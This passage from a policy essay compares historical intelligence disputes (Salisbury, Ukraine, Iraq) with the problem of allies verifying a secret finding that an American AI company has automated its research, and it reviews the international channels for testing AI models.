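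International laboratory results came later, on 12 April, when the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain had asked the OPCW to check its findings, and an OPCW team had collected its own samples from the victims and the area. The OPCW published a summary and put the chemical's name and structure in a confidential report for its member governments. It had a system for protecting confidential information because its founding treaty requires it to protect information about civil and military facilities.

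The OPCW did not say who had made or used the poison. Allies had to judge that from British intelligence, Russia's record and the lack of another suspect. Britain's foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, suggested that the government's scientists had traced the poison to Russia. Their laboratory's chief executive then said on television that they had identified the substance but not where it was made. Critics used the discrepancy to attack the whole case.

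The expulsions are better evidence than the statements that allies believed Britain's finding, because Russia was bound to expel their diplomats in return. Austria and Portugal endorsed the European Union's joint statement but expelled nobody. Some of the governments that did expel diplomats may have acted mainly out of solidarity with Britain.

### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

From autumn 2021 the United States and Britain warned their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. The American director of national intelligence briefed NATO ambassadors in November, and both governments later published parts of what they knew. National Intelligence University (2024) calls a portion of an intelligence report approved for this kind of disclosure a "tearline".

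France and Germany doubted the warnings almost until the invasion on 24 February 2022. They could see the troops, which also appeared in commercial satellite pictures, but doubted that Vladimir Putin would use them. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, later said that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road.

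Memories of Iraq also made European officials cautious. Their own interests probably did too, since Germany bought much of its gas from Russia and a break would be expensive. But French analysts also had a reasonable argument that an invasion would be too costly for Russia. It did prove very costly, and the American officials who correctly predicted the invasion were wrong to expect Kyiv to fall within days.

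METR's two main findings about Anthropic differ in a similar way to findings about troops and intentions. Other governments could test models to confirm that progress was faster, much as they could count tanks. To decide whether AI had caused the faster progress, they would have to interpret more private and ambiguous evidence, so two honest governments could agree that progress was faster but disagree about whether AI was the cause.

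The warnings were useful even before everyone accepted them. National Intelligence University links them to preparations such as evacuation routes for civilians, alternative supply chains and better cyber defences. Allies who see only a 30% chance that a finding about AI is true may also agree to inexpensive precautions, such as tighter security at their own laboratories, but reject limits on research.

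### Existing channels for AI evidence

Governments have created several ways to discuss or test advanced AI together, but none was designed to let an ally inspect a secret finding about research automation.

| Channel | Who may see company evidence | Who may see classified evidence | What they may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and British institutes | Staff of each institute, as far as the company agrees | Cleared officials, if the agency that owns it shares it | What the company or agency permits |
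| International network of institutes | Nobody by right | Nobody by right | Methods and results from joint tests |
| EU AI Office | Its staff and the experts it appoints | Cleared EU officials, if a government shares it | Confidential material only to authorities bound to protect it |
| US–China dialogue | No announced access | No announced access | Whatever each government chooses to tell the other |

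The American and British institutes agreed to work together in April 2024. Later that year they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their results. The companies agreed to the tests, which neither institute could have required. Britain's institute still tests American models and has examined GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability. But in June 2026 American officials told their institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause its public reports. A joint public finding would therefore probably need political approval in Washington.

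Classified evidence would reach allies through intelligence sharing instead. The National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s, and the agency that supplies a secret normally controls who else sees it. So Britain could learn why the NSA had designated a model under Executive Order 14409 but be unable to tell France. If Britain then endorsed the finding, France would have to judge whether British officials had checked it or were only repeating it.

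The international network began in 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. For their first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes used Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. A dispute between governments over a secret model may therefore look political but come from different test settings. The network has no power to demand evidence and no common system for protecting company secrets.

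The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers. It can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe and evaluate the models itself, if necessary with access to the source code. The office is part of the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has also been able to fine those companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets. The Commission may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that protects it adequately.

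This makes the office the closest thing AI has to the secret-keeping body Carnegie and Carson describe, but it has weaknesses as a judge of research automation. The law largely leaves out research and development done before a model reaches the market, and that work would provide the most important evidence. American officials might also not see the office as neutral, since it regulates American companies while European governments try to build up competitors.

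The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks that Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The announcements include no arrangement for either side to inspect the other's companies. The channel might help stop a false alarm from becoming a crisis, but if Washington accused a Chinese laboratory of automating its research, neither side could use the dialogue to prove its case.

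### When the accuser hosts the companies

Allies have more reason to suspect a commercial motive in an American declaration about AI than they had when Kennedy sent Acheson to Paris, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. A finding that one of these companies had automated its research could attract customers and investors, and a finding that a foreign rival had done so could justify restricting that rival. A finding that a model was too dangerous to export could leave allied companies with inferior AI, and June's export controls on two of Anthropic's models gave those companies reason to fear this.

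Europeans have suspected American intelligence of commercial motives before. In 2000 James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, publicly confirmed that the United States had spied on European companies, and said it did so because they paid bribes to win contracts. The European Parliament investigated the NSA's interception network the following year. The NSA now evaluates AI models, so some allies would initially doubt the agency as well as its evidence.

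The developer may also distrust the allies' reviewers. Anthropic might fear that a French reviewer who read its training records would pass something useful to Mistral, the leading French developer. Reviewers from a country with no large AI company would be less of a threat, but such countries tend to have fewer people who could interpret the records. One compromise would be for a mixed team to work inside Anthropic's offices and take out only the conclusions its members had agreed on.

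Allies can learn something about a finding's credibility by looking at who would be hurt by the American response. If the United States slowed its own companies and let foreigners keep using existing models, the finding would be hard to explain as an attempt to promote American business. If it left its companies alone and cut off foreign customers, allies should want much better evidence. But a selfish policy wouldn't prove the finding false, because a president could sincerely believe the evidence and still choose the response that suited American business.

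### What a second institute could confirm

The OPCW's work in Salisbury is a good model for a second test because its team took its own samples. If Britain's institute received only Anthropic's spreadsheet, it could check the arithmetic but would repeat any error in the data. It should instead write its own confidential questions and run them on old and new models. With enough models from 2023 onwards, it could calculate the acceleration factor without using the company's index.

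Such a test could show that the newest models were much better than their predecessors and that the pace of improvement had changed. But an institute would need records and interviews to find out whether the company had supplied every relevant model, when each had finished training, how the company's researchers used the models, how much computing power they had, and who had thought of the important ideas.

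More tests of a company's pace would not show whether AI caused the change. Suppose a French official thinks there is a 60% chance that an American company has doubled its pace and, if it has, a 60% chance that AI is the main cause. The chance that both are true is 36%. If British tests raise the first figure to 95%, the combined chance rises to 57%. Even if Japan and Canada repeated the tests perfectly, the combined chance could not exceed 60% without better evidence about the cause.

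A second institute could do even less to check a claim about a secret foreign laboratory, since the main evidence would probably be messages intercepted by the NSA. Only an ally with its own source inside the laboratory could really confirm the claim, and it would have to check that the two agencies weren't relying on the same informant, as American and British intelligence did with Curveball.

### Signs that allies accept a finding

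A joint statement would be a start, but ten governments also issued one praising Colin Powell's 2003 presentation on Iraq's weapons. It would mean more if each government's experts had received the raw test results, analysed them separately and written down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. The statement could then list who had seen which evidence and where the experts disagreed. It should give probabilities as numbers, because American and British analysts use different words for some of the same probabilities.

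Suppose the American estimate of a company's acceleration was 2.1, the British one 1.8 and the Japanese one 1.9. Publishing all three would be more convincing than publishing a single agreed figure of "about 2", because readers could see that Britain and Japan had not copied the American estimate. If France had seen only a summary, the governments should disclose that in their statement instead of counting France as a fourth confirmation.

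Allies' later actions are harder to fake than their endorsements. A government that believed AI research automation had begun might pay for stronger security at its laboratories, require its companies to report the same figures, or accept limits that also applied to those companies. France's agreement would be especially informative if it burdened Mistral. An ally that endorsed the finding but changed nothing might believe it, or could just as well be trying to stay on good terms with Washington.
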